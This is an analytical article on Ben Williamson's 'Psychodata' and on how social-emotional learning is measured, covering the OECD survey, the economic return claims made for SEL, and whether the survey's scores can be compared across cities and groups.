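# Ben Williamson's "Psychodata" and the measurement of children's social and emotional skills

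## What Williamson set out to show, and how

"Psychodata" is a research article by Ben Williamson, who studies digital technology and education policy at the University of Edinburgh. It is about social-emotional learning (SEL), teaching that aims to develop abilities such as self-control, empathy, persistence and managing emotions. Williamson's central claim is that SEL, as a field of policy, depends on the measurement system that various organisations are building. Teachers cared about these abilities long before anyone surveyed children about them, but a ministry needs numbers to set targets or compare regions. Williamson argues that producing those numbers has become the main activity of SEL's promoters.

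The *Journal of Education Policy* published the article online in October 2019 and in print on 2 January 2021. Although it is cited as Williamson (2021), *Psychodata* was written before the largest survey it discusses had produced any results. That survey belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the intergovernmental body that also runs the PISA school tests. Williamson gave a plainer account of the argument in an October 2019 blog post, which the National Education Policy Center reposted as *Psychodata*. The University of Edinburgh's profile page, *Dr Ben Williamson*, lists two research themes that the article combines: the growth of systems for collecting and circulating data about education, and the rise of "intimate data" on students' psychological states, neural activity and genetic profiles.

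### The vocabulary

The Collaborative for Academic, Social, and Emotional Learning (CASEL), a US organisation, says it created the term SEL to bring coherence to the field. CASEL's *What Is SEL?* divides the subject into self-awareness, self-management, social awareness, relationship skills and responsible decision-making. A lesson in which a pupil works out what made her angry and practises a way of calming down would fall under self-management.

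Economists call similar qualities non-cognitive skills, meaning personal qualities that affect success but that tests of knowledge or reasoning do not capture. Reliability, which can help a school-leaver with middling marks keep a job, is one example. The psychologist Filip De Fruyt rejects the label because he counts cognitive abilities among the building blocks of these skills, and he prefers "social-emotional skills". The economists' term fits their idea of human capital, which treats people's skills and qualities as assets that yield earnings and growth. A welding certificate and the habit of turning up on time are both human capital in this sense.

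To measure such qualities, researchers often borrow the Big Five, which describes personality by openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and hardworking), extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, or its opposite, emotional stability. People usually rate themselves, typically by agreeing or disagreeing with statements. *Myths and realities*, a study of how seriously people answer such questionnaires, calls self-report the prevailing method for non-cognitive factors in both schools and workplaces. *Parenting style and the non-cognitive development of high school student*, a study of teenagers in rural China, used only 15 statements, three for each trait.

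Routine research now combines these ideas. *The impact of boarding schools on the development of cognitive and non-cognitive abilities* describes non-cognitive abilities as "a fundamental component of human capital" and measures them with the Big Five and a short scale for grit, or perseverance. The analysis therefore treats teenagers' opinions of how organised they are as a measure of human capital.

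Williamson uses the term "psychodata" for statistics about students' psychological qualities that are produced by combining psychological measurement with economic analysis. Scores from a personality questionnaire are psychological data, and they become psychodata when analysts use them to predict grades, employment or growth.

An examination mark differs from psychodata because it records whether a pupil knew something, and a second marker can check the answer. Nobody can check in the same way whether a child is "curious". Ordinary school records log events, such as an absence or a detention. Professionals collect clinical data to diagnose or treat a particular patient, whereas the OECD wants to describe and compare populations.

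In practice, psychodata is hard to separate from medical and attendance records. According to the technical annex of the OECD's *Social and Emotional Skills for Better Lives*, the report on the survey's 2023 round, students also stated how often they had recently arrived late and whether they had felt "cheerful and in good spirits". The survey's five well-being statements match, almost word for word, the WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for depression. Psychodata differs from these other records largely in how analysts use the answers.

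### From one answer to a policy table

If a 15-year-old in Bogotá ticks "agree" for the statement "I keep working on a task until it is finished", the OECD scores the answer as 3 on a five-point scale from 0 to 4. It reverses the scoring for negatively worded statements, so a higher number always means more of the skill. A statistical model then combines the 3 with the student's answers to the other statements about persistence to estimate a single score, on a scale with a mean of about 500 and a standard deviation of about 100.

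The analysis now moves from the individual student to groups. Bogotá had 91,501 eligible 15-year-olds in 1,146 schools in 2023, and the survey drew a random sample to represent them. The OECD's reader's guide to *Social and Emotional Skills for Better Lives* places persistence in a domain called task performance, the OECD's counterpart to conscientiousness in the Big Five. Analysts can compare persistence scores with school grades, parents' occupations or the job a student expects to have at 30. A 10-point difference between two groups appears in the table as an effect size of 0.10, half of what researchers conventionally call small.

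After the survey's first round in 2019, the OECD told policymakers in *A new approach to look beyond academic learning* that persistence and curiosity were the skills most strongly related to school grades. It also described the skills in the survey as "highly predictive for labour-market and social success". This gives a minister a reason to pay for a persistence programme, although no one has watched the students surveyed finish a task or asked whether the task was worth finishing.

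Many people helped turn the tick into data. Psychologists chose the statements, and translators put them into other languages. The Ayrton Senna Institute in São Paulo supported the psychometric development, and a contractor, 2E Estudios y Evaluaciones, processed and scaled the 2023 data. Williamson uses the term "data infrastructure" for the people, organisations, money, software, categories and instruments that together make large-scale measurement possible. He also includes the desires of those involved, because what people want from the numbers affects which numbers they collect.

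Policy infrastructure is the wider term. It takes in all the organisations, expert knowledge, concepts and techniques that make a policy area workable, including campaign groups and teacher training. In the case of SEL, Williamson writes, the policy infrastructure "to a large extent is its data system". "Disassembling", the word in his subtitle, means taking this arrangement apart to see what it consists of and who joined the pieces. He sorts them into six components:

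1. Expertise: psychologists and economists, among them Angela Duckworth and James Heckman, treat personal qualities as predictors of economic outcomes, a combination he calls psycho-economic expertise.
2. Think tank and philanthropic coalitions: bodies such as CASEL, the Aspen Institute and the Templeton Foundation turn research into digests and consensus statements that officials can act on.
3. Investment: foundations, governments and private investors fund programmes and products, encouraged by calculations of the financial return on SEL.
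4. Commercial platforms: sellers of edtech, meaning digital products for schools, bring SEL into classrooms through tools such as ClassDojo and collect data there at a speed no ministry can match.
5. Local policy: authorities fit SEL to their own priorities, as the UK's Department for Education did with "character" and California did when it tied measures of "growth mindset", the belief that ability can grow, to school accountability.
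6. Global metrics: the OECD's Survey on Social and Emotional Skills (SSES), which was still called a "Study" in 2019, seeks a common international scale and connects it to economic outcomes.

Central governments feature less in this list than a reader might expect in an article on policy. Williamson argues that SEL grew out of networks spanning the public, private and charitable sectors, and that investment has begun to outpace official decisions.

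### What the method can support

Williamson worked from public documents, presentations, interviews and websites, mainly from the UK and the US. He gathered them by following links between projects and actors, for example from a report to its funder, from the funder's website to other grantees, and from a grantee's conference to an economist or a software firm.

Material of this kind is good evidence of links, funding and stated aims. The OECD's stated aims closely match Williamson's account. In its brochure *Social and Emotional Skills*, produced while the survey was being developed, the OECD calls the absence of reliable metrics "a major barrier" to progress in the field and presents the survey as the remedy. But it also reports that these skills had already been rising on the policy agenda for some years, and CASEL had named and defined the field without a common international scale. The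 documents therefore support the claim that SEL's promoters saw measurement as what the field lacked. They give less support to Williamson's stronger claim that building the data infrastructure is what makes SEL possible as a policy area.

The method cannot show what happens to pupils. A reader cannot tell from a company's count of the schools using its app whether a given teacher records behaviour every hour or gave up after a week, or from a funding announcement whether children became more persistent, more anxious or neither. Williamson sometimes claims more than the method can show. In the National Education Policy Center post, he writes that psycho-economic calculations are already "governing teachers' practices", a claim that only research in classrooms could test.

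Following the actors also favours those who publish material about SEL over, for example, a school authority that looked at it and lost interest. Williamson did most of his tracing in the UK and the US, but of the 23 places the OECD lists with data from the 2019 and 2023 rounds of the survey, none is in the UK and only one, Houston, is in the US. Most of the officials who had to decide what to do with the scores therefore worked elsewhere.

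Williamson describes SEL as a field still in the making, "inchoate" and in some ways incoherent, with parts that only partly connect. He writes that a coherent system of measurement may be the ultimate goal, but organisations currently measure SEL in many ways, with different concepts and politics. His main example is the OECD's use of the Big Five, which fits poorly with frameworks that other groups took from positive psychology (the study of strengths and well-being) and from youth development.

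The two organisations' lists don't match. CASEL includes recognising unjust social norms and weighing the ethical consequences of a decision, but the OECD has no scale for either. The OECD scores "energy", with "works long hours" as an example, and CASEL has no equivalent. A pupil who organises a protest against an unfair school rule would be showing social awareness in CASEL's terms, while the OECD's questionnaire might measure her assertiveness.

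These differences matter for the central claim, because if the field's leading organisations do not agree on what they are measuring, no single data system can be holding the field together yet. Williamson's thesis is most convincing as an account of what these organisations were trying to build in 2019.

### Two objections to SEL

The article is a critique as well as a description. Williamson put his objection most directly in an earlier piece for the news site The Conversation, *Why education is embracing Facebook-style personality profiling for schoolchildren* (2018). He warned that the OECD's test could turn public education away from knowledge and understanding and towards "personality modification" for economic advantage. He wrote that the test treats children as "little indicators of future labour markets".

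The same article compared the survey with Cambridge Analytica, the firm that reportedly harvested personality data from up to 50 million Facebook users to target voters. Both drew on the Big Five, but the firm allegedly profiled people without their knowledge to influence them individually, while the OECD questions a sample of students through their schools and reports on groups. Their use of the same personality model is weak evidence that the survey causes similar harm, and Williamson's economic argument does not depend on the comparison.

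He also objects to the power of experts. When psychologists and economists define the qualities a child should have, a question about what education is for can seem like a technical one. Gillborn (2025) continues this line of criticism in the journal that published "Psychodata", arguing that UK education policy treats psychology as a privileged discipline and that official enthusiasm for randomised trials helps sustain this status.

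American conservatives attacked SEL in the same period for different reasons. Effrem and Robbins (2019) subtitled their white paper for the Pioneer Institute, a Boston think tank, "K-12 Education as New-Age Nanny State". They call the evidence for SEL thin and its privacy risks significant, but their deeper complaint is about authority. In the Pioneer Institute's announcement, *New Study Finds Multiple Problems with Push for Social-Emotional Learning*, Robbins accepts that people may direct their own moral and emotional development, or their children's, but objects to government vendors doing it. The white paper describes the OECD survey as surveillance that reaches into home and family life, in an extract on the website of the campaign group Parents' Rights In Education.

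The two critiques overlap. To explain the OECD's motives, the extract quotes two sentences that also appear in Williamson's article for The Conversation, but credits them to a financial news service. Both sides also fear that SEL will crowd out academic knowledge. They would disagree about a state school that taught empathy and collected no data on it. Effrem and Robbins would still object, because the state would be shaping children's values, but Williamson's argument against economic measurement would barely apply. His argument would apply to a personality-tracking app that parents chose and paid for in the hope of raising their child's future earnings, whereas Effrem and Robbins's objection to state influence would not.

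## How emotional skills came to be valued as economic assets

Williamson's political argument is that psychologists and economists together recast emotion and character as predictors of economic success. In his account, think tanks and foundations turned that research into policy, and the prospect of a financial return gave investors a reason to want these qualities measured. The OECD came to value them more as machines took over routine work. Williamson concludes that social and emotional learning is a case of "psychocracy", Joram Feitsma's word for government directed from above by psychological expertise. The claim about psychologists and economists is the best supported of these, and the claim about psychocracy is the least.

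### Character as a predictor

James Heckman, a Nobel laureate in economics at the University of Chicago, came to the subject by studying the GED, an exam that Americans who drop out of high school can take to earn a certificate officially equal to a diploma. Heckman and his colleagues found that people who passed it knew about as much as high school graduates with no further education, but earned much less. He concluded that they lacked qualities the exam could not measure, such as persistence or reliability. He saw a similar pattern in the Perry Preschool experiment, which began in Michigan in the 1960s. The children's early gains in IQ faded, yet as adults they earned more and committed fewer crimes than the comparison group.

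Angela Duckworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, used questionnaires to measure "grit", which she defined as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. In 2007 she and her colleagues reported that grit scores helped predict which cadets would get through their first summer at the West Point military academy. A year later Heckman and Duckworth, with the economists Lex Borghans and Bas ter Weel, published a long survey article on the economics and psychology of personality traits. Williamson has in mind this combination of psychologists' personality scales and the outcomes economists wanted to predict.

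Belfield, Bowden and colleagues (2015), in *The Economic Value of Social and Emotional Learning*, took their definition of a personality trait from that survey article and then estimated the economic value of such traits. In the American studies they reviewed, a one-standard-deviation improvement in measures such as self-esteem was associated with earnings about 4 to 15 per cent higher. On a bell-shaped scale, someone one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84 per cent of people. Using the low estimate of 4 per cent, they valued the gain at $23,000 over the lifetime of a child then in third grade, but they warned that few programmes could produce so large an improvement.

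Williamson is therefore right that the two disciplines worked together and treated character as a predictor. But the field already existed, and the economists gave it a new justification. CASEL dates from 1994, well before Heckman and Duckworth worked together, and its founders were concerned with children's health, behaviour and relationships as well as their schoolwork.

The predictions are also weaker than the publicity suggested. A 2017 meta-analysis led by the psychologist Marcus Credé found that grit was hard to distinguish from conscientiousness and only modestly related to academic performance. Belfield and colleagues point out that high pay may raise self-esteem as well as result from it.

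### Openness and years of schooling

The OECD has since tested the predictive claim on adults in many countries. *How do social and emotional skills matter for education and cognitive skills?*, a chapter in a 2025 OECD report, uses the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which included a short Big Five questionnaire. The chapter compares people aged 25 to 65 of the same gender and age, with similar parental education, immigrant background and households. On average, those who scored one standard deviation higher on openness had 0.4 more years of education. The difference was 0.2 years in Canada and 0.8 in Italy.

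Conscientiousness, the trait closest to grit, was associated with only 0.1 more years of schooling. Two of its components, being organised and being productive, had no significant association with it, which the OECD calls "counterintuitive". Sociable people had slightly less education than others.

These results do not show that making a child more open would keep her in education longer. The adults described their personalities in 2023, and many had left school decades earlier. A 55-year-old who went to university may be curious partly because she went. The OECD raises this possibility and cites a German study of a reform that shortened the academic school track by a year. Students under the shorter system became more extraverted and less emotionally stable, so schooling can change the traits that supposedly predict how long people stay in education.

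Childhood ability could also explain the association. The analysts did not adjust for the adults' ability as children, and a quick child may both enjoy new ideas and find it easy to stay in education. To show that openness itself leads to more education, researchers would have to raise openness in a randomly chosen group of children, confirm that it had risen, and then count their years of education.

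Differences between countries and groups are a further reason for caution. The association between openness and educational attainment was stronger among older adults (0.5 years, against 0.3 for those under 45) and, in about half the countries, among people whose parents had not been to university. The OECD suggests that personality matters more when access to education is unequal. If so, a government could weaken the link by providing more places in education, without trying to change people's personalities. The chapter nevertheless describes openness as playing a prominent role "in shaping educational attainment", which presents a correlation as a cause. Williamson's complaint about predictive statistics applies to that wording.

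### From research to policy

CASEL reviewed programmes and advised states and school districts. The Aspen Institute, a Washington think tank, convened a national commission on social, emotional and academic development in 2016, published a consensus statement from its scientists, and issued final recommendations in 2019. The John Templeton Foundation, which has a long-standing interest in character, paid for research in the US and the UK.

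However, shared funding is weak evidence of a shared purpose. Templeton supported Duckworth's work on grit, but it also supported the Jubilee Centre for Character and Virtues at the University of Birmingham, whose scholars draw on Aristotle. The centre values perseverance only when it serves moral and civic ends, since people can also persevere in fraud. A map linking Templeton to both projects is accurate about the funding, but it does not establish that the recipients agreed about the purpose of character.

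In the US, advocates saw an opportunity in the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015. The law required states to judge schools on at least one indicator of "school quality or student success" besides test scores and graduation rates, and a measure of social-emotional skills might have qualified. Most states chose chronic absence instead. A group of large Californian school districts, however, included students' answers to questions about growth mindset and self-management in their own school ratings.

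Duckworth had advised the Californian project but left over the use of its scores to judge schools. She told the New York Times in 2016 that this was a bad idea, and she wrote an opinion article for the paper headlined "Don't Grade Schools on Grit". Her reasons included her own research on reference bias, the error that arises when students judge themselves by different standards. The Aspen commission was also wary of using such measures to hold schools accountable. Both wanted better measurement, but for research and for improving teaching.

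This fits poorly with an account in which experts build instruments in order to govern. Williamson could answer that the inventor of a scale does not control its use, as happened in California, where the districts went ahead without Duckworth, the best-known expert in the field. But it was officials who made that decision, against her advice.

English ministers preferred the word "character". Nicky Morgan, education secretary from 2014 to 2016, wanted England to lead the world in teaching character and resilience, and offered schools grants and awards for it. In 2019 the Department for Education published non-statutory guidance based on six questions that schools could use to review their own provision, with no call to test pupils' character. English policy thus adopted much of the language without the data system that Williamson considers central.

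### Investors and the eleven-dollar return

Investors enter the argument partly through the social impact bond, which despite its name is a contract for payment by results. It works roughly like this:

1. A public authority picks an outcome it wants, such as fewer school suspensions, and states what it will pay for it.
2. Private investors put up the money for a programme, often through an intermediary that manages the contract.
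3. A charity or company runs the programme in schools.
4. An evaluator measures the outcome, ideally against similar pupils who did not take part.
5. If the result meets the target, the authority repays the investors with a profit. If it does not, they lose some or all of their money.

Suppose investors spend $1 million on lessons in self-control for 2,000 pupils, and a city promises them $1.1 million if suspensions fall by a fifth. Their payment depends on the number of suspensions. The lessons might also make the pupils kinder, or better paid at 40, but kindness is hard to write into a contract and no investor will wait decades to be repaid. Williamson argues that such contracts create demand for quick, countable measures of what social and emotional learning does.

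A bond for preschool places in Utah shows how much payments to investors can depend on the measure used. Goldman Sachs and the investor J. B. Pritzker were to be paid for each child who had seemed likely to need special education but did not use it. In the first group, a vocabulary test identified 110 children as likely to need it, and only one later used it. The investors were paid, and researchers objected that the test had greatly exaggerated the number of children at risk. The contract relied on a vocabulary test and school records, which also limits Williamson's claim, because it shows that the measure investors need does not have to be psychodata.

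The best-known argument for investing in SEL is that it returns 11 dollars for every dollar spent. The ratio comes from a longer report that the same economists had issued in February 2015, Belfield, Klapp and colleagues (2015), in *The Economic Value of Social and Emotional Learning*. CASEL and the NoVo Foundation requested the study, and NoVo paid for it. The economists picked six programmes that already had evidence of success and estimated costs and benefits per pupil, in 2013 dollars:

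| Programme | Effect to which they gave a price | Cost | Benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Rs | Aggression, ADHD symptoms, social competence | $680 | $8,320 | 12.2 |
| Positive Action | Bullying | $510 | $2,580 | 5.1 |
| Life Skills Training | Delinquency | $130 | $450 | 3.5 |
| Second Step | Physical aggression | $440 | $4,320 | 9.8 |
| Responsive Classroom | Maths and reading scores | $900 | $8,920 | 9.9 |
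| Social and Emotional Training (Sweden) | Drug use | $540 | $7,510 | 13.9 |

A reduction in aggression has no market price, so the economists used "shadow prices", estimates of what society would pay for things that aren't bought and sold. They applied this method to 4Rs, a literacy course with weekly lessons on conflict and respect. Researchers had randomly assigned 18 New York primary schools to run the course or carry on as usual. After two years, teachers' ratings showed small improvements, enough to move a typical child from the middle of the range of problem behaviour to about the 45th percentile. Belfield and colleagues used US spending on children with ADHD and conduct disorders to value the improvement at $2,490 for ADHD symptoms, $1,360 for social competence and $4,470 for aggression, which add up to the $8,320.

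In the journal version, published that December, Belfield and colleagues decided that the three ratings almost certainly described overlapping behaviour, so adding them counted the same improvement more than once. They instead priced a single outcome and adjusted it for how common such problems are. The benefit of 4Rs fell to $1,770 per pupil, and its benefit-cost ratio fell from about 12 to under 3. Under their most pessimistic assumptions, the programme cost more than it returned. Other estimates rose. The benefit of Responsive Classroom, for example, went up to $13,320 when they averaged three estimates of how test scores affect earnings. Changes of this size within a year show how much the ratios depend on the analysts' choices.

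Responsive Classroom, which trains teachers in how to run a class, had the weakest case for inclusion. A randomised trial in 24 schools found no significant overall effect on maths or reading. Belfield and colleagues counted only the gains in schools that followed the programme closely, and those schools may have differed from the rest in other ways. The economists acknowledge that the costs would exceed the benefits if they used the average result for all the schools. The Swedish estimate has a different weakness, because it comes from a non-randomised comparison of two schools with a third.

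The average ratio of 11 is hard to reproduce. Belfield and colleagues call it a "weighted average" and also explain it as the return on a dollar spread equally across the six programmes, but the ratios in the table average about 9, and pooling all the costs and benefits gives 10. The journal article covers only four of the programmes and gives no overall ratio, and its authors write that they "are not representative of SEL generally".

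Those who promoted the number left out these cautions. CASEL's *The Economic Value of Social and Emotional Learning*, a web page promoting the study, gives 11 to 1 as the return on "high-quality, research-validated" programmes as a whole. The seller of Second Step also advertises the ratio, in *Human Skills Programs Studied Return $11 for Every $1 Invested*, and cites the journal article, which does not contain it.

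Belfield and colleagues could price fewer than half the outcomes that researchers had measured, so the true return might be higher than their estimate. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the whole exercise, but the missing prices also bring their work closest to Williamson's critique. The 4Rs trial, for example, measured symptoms of depression, but these had no shadow price, so any relief from depression added nothing to the total. The economists warn that policymakers may go from ignoring the economic value of these skills to considering only the effects that analysts can price.

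An investor could not collect most of these returns in any case. The entire estimated benefit of Responsive Classroom is higher future earnings, which would go to the pupils and, through tax, partly to the government. Even if society gains $11 for every $1 spent, a city may receive too little extra money to repay investors.

### Human skills and automated work

Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, has often argued that the things easiest to teach and test are also the easiest to automate. He concludes that schools should give more attention to abilities machines lack. Williamson uses the phrase "human-computer capital" to describe how social and emotional qualities become valuable because they complement the machines people work with.

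Labour market data give this argument some support. The economist David Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the US workforce between 1980 and 2012. But Deming studied what jobs involve, and this growth does not show that teenagers' questionnaire answers predict how good they will be at those jobs. The forecast also depended on a clear division between routine work for machines and all other work for people, which language models have since blurred.

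The OECD always had reasons other than automation for measuring these skills. Schleicher did not mention automation when he presented the first results of the student survey on the OECD's education blog. He began with employers and added that "what isn't measured rarely gets improved", which is close to the belief Williamson attributes to the whole field. But he also discussed well-being at length, reporting that optimistic students were more satisfied with life and less anxious about tests. He suggested that schools might drive out curiosity by expecting compliance, a criticism many opponents of the survey would share.

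The discussion still kept returning to work. Schleicher advised that an introvert who wants to go into sales could learn to be more comfortable with people, and that an extravert interested in machine learning might practise avoiding social interaction. In these examples, the job a young person wants determines which temperament they should develop, though the OECD plainly has other aims too.

### Psychocracy and the politics of 2025 and 2026

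"Psychocracy" would be the right word only if officials acted on what psychological experts tell them. Experts have influenced the vocabulary of SEL and the reasons people give for funding it, but the recent record of the US and English governments suggests that politicians take up or drop this expertise as it suits them.

In a February 2025 letter, the US Education Department warned schools that they could lose federal funding over race-based programming, as Education Week (2025) reported. A follow-up document listed social-emotional learning among the terms that schools had allegedly used to disguise discrimination, and CASEL defended the field to the federal government. By May, according to Chalkbeat (2025), court challenges had put on hold a related demand that states accept the department's reading of civil rights law. A federal judge in Maryland struck down the February letter in August,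 and the department dropped its appeal in January 2026.

The department also cancelled $1 billion in grants meant to bring more mental health professionals into schools, K-12 Dive reports. It did so on 30 April 2025 and told Congress that it would "re-envision and re-compete" the funds, according to the Associated Press in Newsday. The grants paid for staff, not SEL lessons, so the cancellation shows the administration's attitude to student support more than any policy on SEL itself. The Every Student Succeeds Act remains in force, and federal law still leaves the curriculum to states and districts, which can go on teaching SEL.

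The economic language has lasted better than the SEL label. Education Week (2026) reported in July that the department had redirected money from cancelled education grants to other programmes, and that its new competitions for teacher training favoured "career pathways and workforce readiness". Second Step's phrase "human skills" would fit easily into an application to one of these competitions. Williamson's objection to treating children's qualities as economic assets may therefore still apply after the policy field he described has gone.

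England has no national SEL programme or national score for pupils' social and emotional skills. State schools must teach health education, which includes recognising and talking about emotions, and revised guidance on it took effect in September 2026. Since November 2025 the schools inspectorate, Ofsted, has graded schools on "personal development and well-being". Inspectors judge what the school provides and do not give individual pupils a score.

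## The OECD survey and whether its scores can be compared

Governments that want a national score for pupils' social and emotional skills can pay to join the OECD's Survey on Social and Emotional Skills (SSES). The survey is the most ambitious part of the data infrastructure Williamson described. Its two rounds of data can now be used to test his description of it as personality profiling, and to examine whether the same score means the same thing in different cities.

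### From answers to scores

The 2019 round took place in ten cities, but the OECD's later reports leave out Moscow and list nine. In 2023 six whole countries and ten cities or regions took part, and fieldwork ran from March in Spain to the following January in Delhi, according to the OECD. The target for each site is 3,000 students, 500 teachers and 75 schools. Every site surveys 15-year-olds, and surveying 10-year-olds became optional in 2023.

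A third round runs from 2025 to 2027. The Educational Research Institute, which organises the study in Poland, lists the main study for autumn 2026 and the results for the end of 2027 in its guide, *Survey on Social and Emotional Skills*. The OECD's *SSES Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists an international fee of €150,000 per site, before local costs.

A statistical model combines a student's agree-or-disagree answers into one score for each skill, on a scale where 100 points are about one standard deviation. In this model, a student with more of a skill is more likely to choose a higher answer over the one just below it. Statements that separate students more sharply count for more in the score.

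Some people agree with almost any survey statement. A student who agrees both that she finishes her work and that she gives up easily reveals little about her persistence. The OECD used 25 pairs of positively and negatively worded statements to estimate this tendency and allowed for it when testing the scales.

In 2019 teachers and parents rated the students too. Their ratings showed patterns consistent with the students' own, so in 2023 the OECD used only students' ratings of themselves, as it explains in *Nurturing Social and Emotional Learning Across the Globe*.

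### Personality under the name of skills

A trait is what a person tends to do, and a skill is what she can do when she needs to. The OECD lists "good at public speaking" as an example of high sociability and "avoids public speaking" as an example of low sociability. A shy pupil can fit both if she gives an excellent speech when her teacher asks for one but avoids speaking in public the rest of the time.

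Other scales more clearly describe temperament. The OECD gives being generally in a good mood as an example of optimism, and being relaxed most of the time as an example of stress resistance. Some statements are about ability, such as "I am able to defend my interests when they are challenged", but students are still estimating their own ability.

In *Assessment Framework of the OECD Study on Social and Emotional Skills*, Kankaraš and Suarez-Alvarez (2019) match each of the survey's domains to one of the Big Five traits. Extraversion becomes "engaging with others", for example, and agreeableness becomes "collaboration". They prefer the word "skills" to "traits" because it suggests that people can change and develop, but they also cite research showing that the Big Five traits can change. In one study that measured adults twice over four years, those who had lost their jobs changed in agreeableness,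 conscientiousness and openness. The possibility of change therefore does not distinguish skills from traits.

They give better reasons for using the Big Five as a framework. Researchers have found the same five dimensions in many countries, and psychologists who started from descriptions of children found similar ones. One team collected more than 50,000 descriptions that parents gave of their children, reduced them to 141 statements, and matched the results to the Big Five. But in later research in five countries, only three of the five dimensions appeared consistently at both ages 9 to 11 and ages 12 to 14. The OECD chose to report 15 narrower qualities partly because they predict outcomes better than the broad dimensions and give teachers something more specific to work on.

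These are good arguments for using the Big Five to describe how children differ, but they do not show that a child with a higher score is better at anything. Outside researchers have also treated the scores as personality measures. Ksenia Rozhkova and Karen Avanesyan used the 2019 data on more than 44,000 students to study how personality traits affect school results, according to EducationHQ's *Conscientiousness and open-mindedness help improve academic performance*.

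The OECD has since changed its emphasis from "malleability" to "teachability". A quality is malleable if anything can change it, including family life or friendships, and teachable if educators can change it on purpose. The OECD's example of a malleable quality that schools would struggle to teach is the ability to form healthy attachments. By contrast, many school programmes have improved children's control of their anger.

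Whether a skill can be taught is a more useful test for an education ministry, and many of the survey's scales have not yet passed it. In a 2023 review, the OECD found robust evidence for 12 of the 23 skills it examined, and moderate, limited or unclear evidence for the other 11. It named nine as the most teachable, but the 2023 survey reported scores for only five of them: empathy, self-control, assertiveness, stress resistance and emotional control. The OECD had also tried to measure co-operation, but dropped the scale because it did not meet technical standards. In the review, the OECD also answered criticism of its framework. The review was part of a project to supplement self-reports with more direct assessments.

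For the third round, the OECD has largely conceded the critics' point. It describes a change "from measuring traits to directly measuring skills" and says it will no longer measure preferences or habits. Buenos Aires is joining the survey, and *Potenciar el bienestar en el aula* (2025), from its education ministry's evaluation unit (UEICEE), describes the new design. The pilot version covers 12 qualities and defines each as an ability. It drops energy, optimism and trust, and adds communication and social problem-solving. The method has changed less than the definitions, because only empathy has a test that asks students to respond to a described situation. The OECD still relies on self-report for the other qualities.

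Williamson was right that the first two rounds mostly measured personality. But this does little to support his comparison with Cambridge Analytica, which needed to estimate each voter's traits. The OECD only needs to survey enough students to describe a population.

### What the 2023 scores allow analysts to compare

Before comparing groups, analysts need to check that a questionnaire works the same way in each of them, a property called measurement invariance. The OECD tests for three levels of it:

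| Level | What must be the same in every group | What analysts may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong together | Neither scores nor their links with other things |
| Metric | Also how strongly each statement reflects the skill | Links, such as the one between persistence and grades |
| Scalar | Also the typical answer of students with the same amount of the skill | Average scores |

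Suppose that students in two cities respond to three statements about persistence, and that the statements belong together in both places. The scale has then reached the configural level. Statisticians can describe the answer to each statement like this:

expected answer = starting point + slope × persistence

If each statement has the same slope in both cities, say 0.8, the scale has reached the metric level. Suppose that the starting point is also the same in both cities, at 2.0, for every statement except one. In the second city, the translated word for "task" suggests something quick and easy, so more students say they finish their tasks, and the starting point for that statement is 2.6. A student there answers 0.6 higher on that statement than an equally persistent student in the first city, and 0.2 higher on average across the three statements. If students' average answers have a standard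 deviation of 0.8, the translation alone adds 25 points to the second city's score on the OECD's scale. An analyst can still test whether more persistent students get better grades within each city, but cannot tell which city has the more persistent students.

According to the OECD's technical annex, all 15 of the survey's scales reached the metric level across sites in 2023, and none reached the scalar level. The OECD says the metric level does not permit comparisons of average scores. The OECD also states in the annex that all the scales meet its reporting criteria. Both statements can be true, because a scale can be good enough for studying correlations but unfit for ranking cities, though a hurried reader could miss the difference.

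Public descriptions of the survey make that mistake more likely. Introducing its technical report on the 2023 round, the OECD says that standard procedures "ensure the results are comparable and meaningful". These ensure that students answer the same questions in the same conditions, but not that they understand the questions in the same way. The Polish organisers go further in the Educational Research Institute's *Poland joins the International Survey on Social and Emotional Skills (SSES)*, saying that the survey allows people to compare levels of these skills among countries.

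The OECD's main 2023 report concentrates on how skills predict outcomes such as grades and well-being, and the metric level is enough for that. But the OECD also says in the report that international comparisons can help answer whether some education systems are better than others at promoting certain skills. Answering that from these scores requires comparing average scores, which the metric level doesn't allow. The OECD also built "trend scales" from the statements common to both rounds, for analyses that compare sites from 2019 and 2023. The metric level is enough to compare correlations in these analyses, but not averages.

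Comparisons within a site can have the same weakness. Ten of the 15 scales reached the scalar level for gender, but stress resistance did not. The OECD nevertheless uses the gap in stress resistance between boys and girls as its example of how to interpret differences between groups. Only five scales reached the scalar level for comparisons between 10- and 15-year-olds, so one of the best-known findings of the 2019 round, that the older students rated themselves lower on most skills, calls for caution.

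The OECD separately checked each scale's reliability, meaning whether answers to its statements were consistent with one another. It used Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1, and treated 0.7 as acceptable. Of the 225 combinations of scale and site, 178 were above 0.7.

Most of the 47 weaker results came from three sites. Delhi had 15, one for every scale, with a low of 0.40 for energy. Kudus in Indonesia had ten and Sobral in Brazil had seven. Helsinki, Spain and the two Italian sites had none. Delhi also took part too late for the OECD to include its students when estimating the scoring model, so the OECD scored them using a model based on other students' answers.

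At a reliability of 0.40, more than half of the variation in students' scores is noise. Random noise largely cancels out in an average over thousands of students, but it weakens correlations, which the metric level is supposed to let analysts compare. A correlation shrinks in proportion to the square root of the reliability. If the true correlation between energy and grades were 0.30 everywhere, an analyst with perfect records of grades would find about 0.27 in a site with a reliability of 0.80, but only 0.19 in Delhi. Unless she corrected for this, she might conclude that energy was less closely related to grades in Delhi.

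### When students judge themselves by their classmates

Even scalar invariance would not have ruled out differences in how strictly students judge themselves. The test for it can detect a single statement that students in one city answer differently from the rest. But if those students judge themselves more strictly on every statement, all their answers fall together, and the model estimates a lower level of the skill.

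Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) looked for this kind of error in three studies of 229,685 adolescents, reported in *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*. Angela Duckworth, whose research helped popularize grit, was a co-author.

In the largest study, 206,589 students in 562 Mexican high schools answered a questionnaire about grit. The same schools took part in 2012 and 2013, so the researchers could compare students from the same school whose classmates were stronger in one year than in the other. Students with better grades rated themselves higher in grit (standardised coefficient 0.43), but students rated themselves lower when their schoolmates had better grades (−0.25). The pattern was the same but weaker for test scores in maths and reading.

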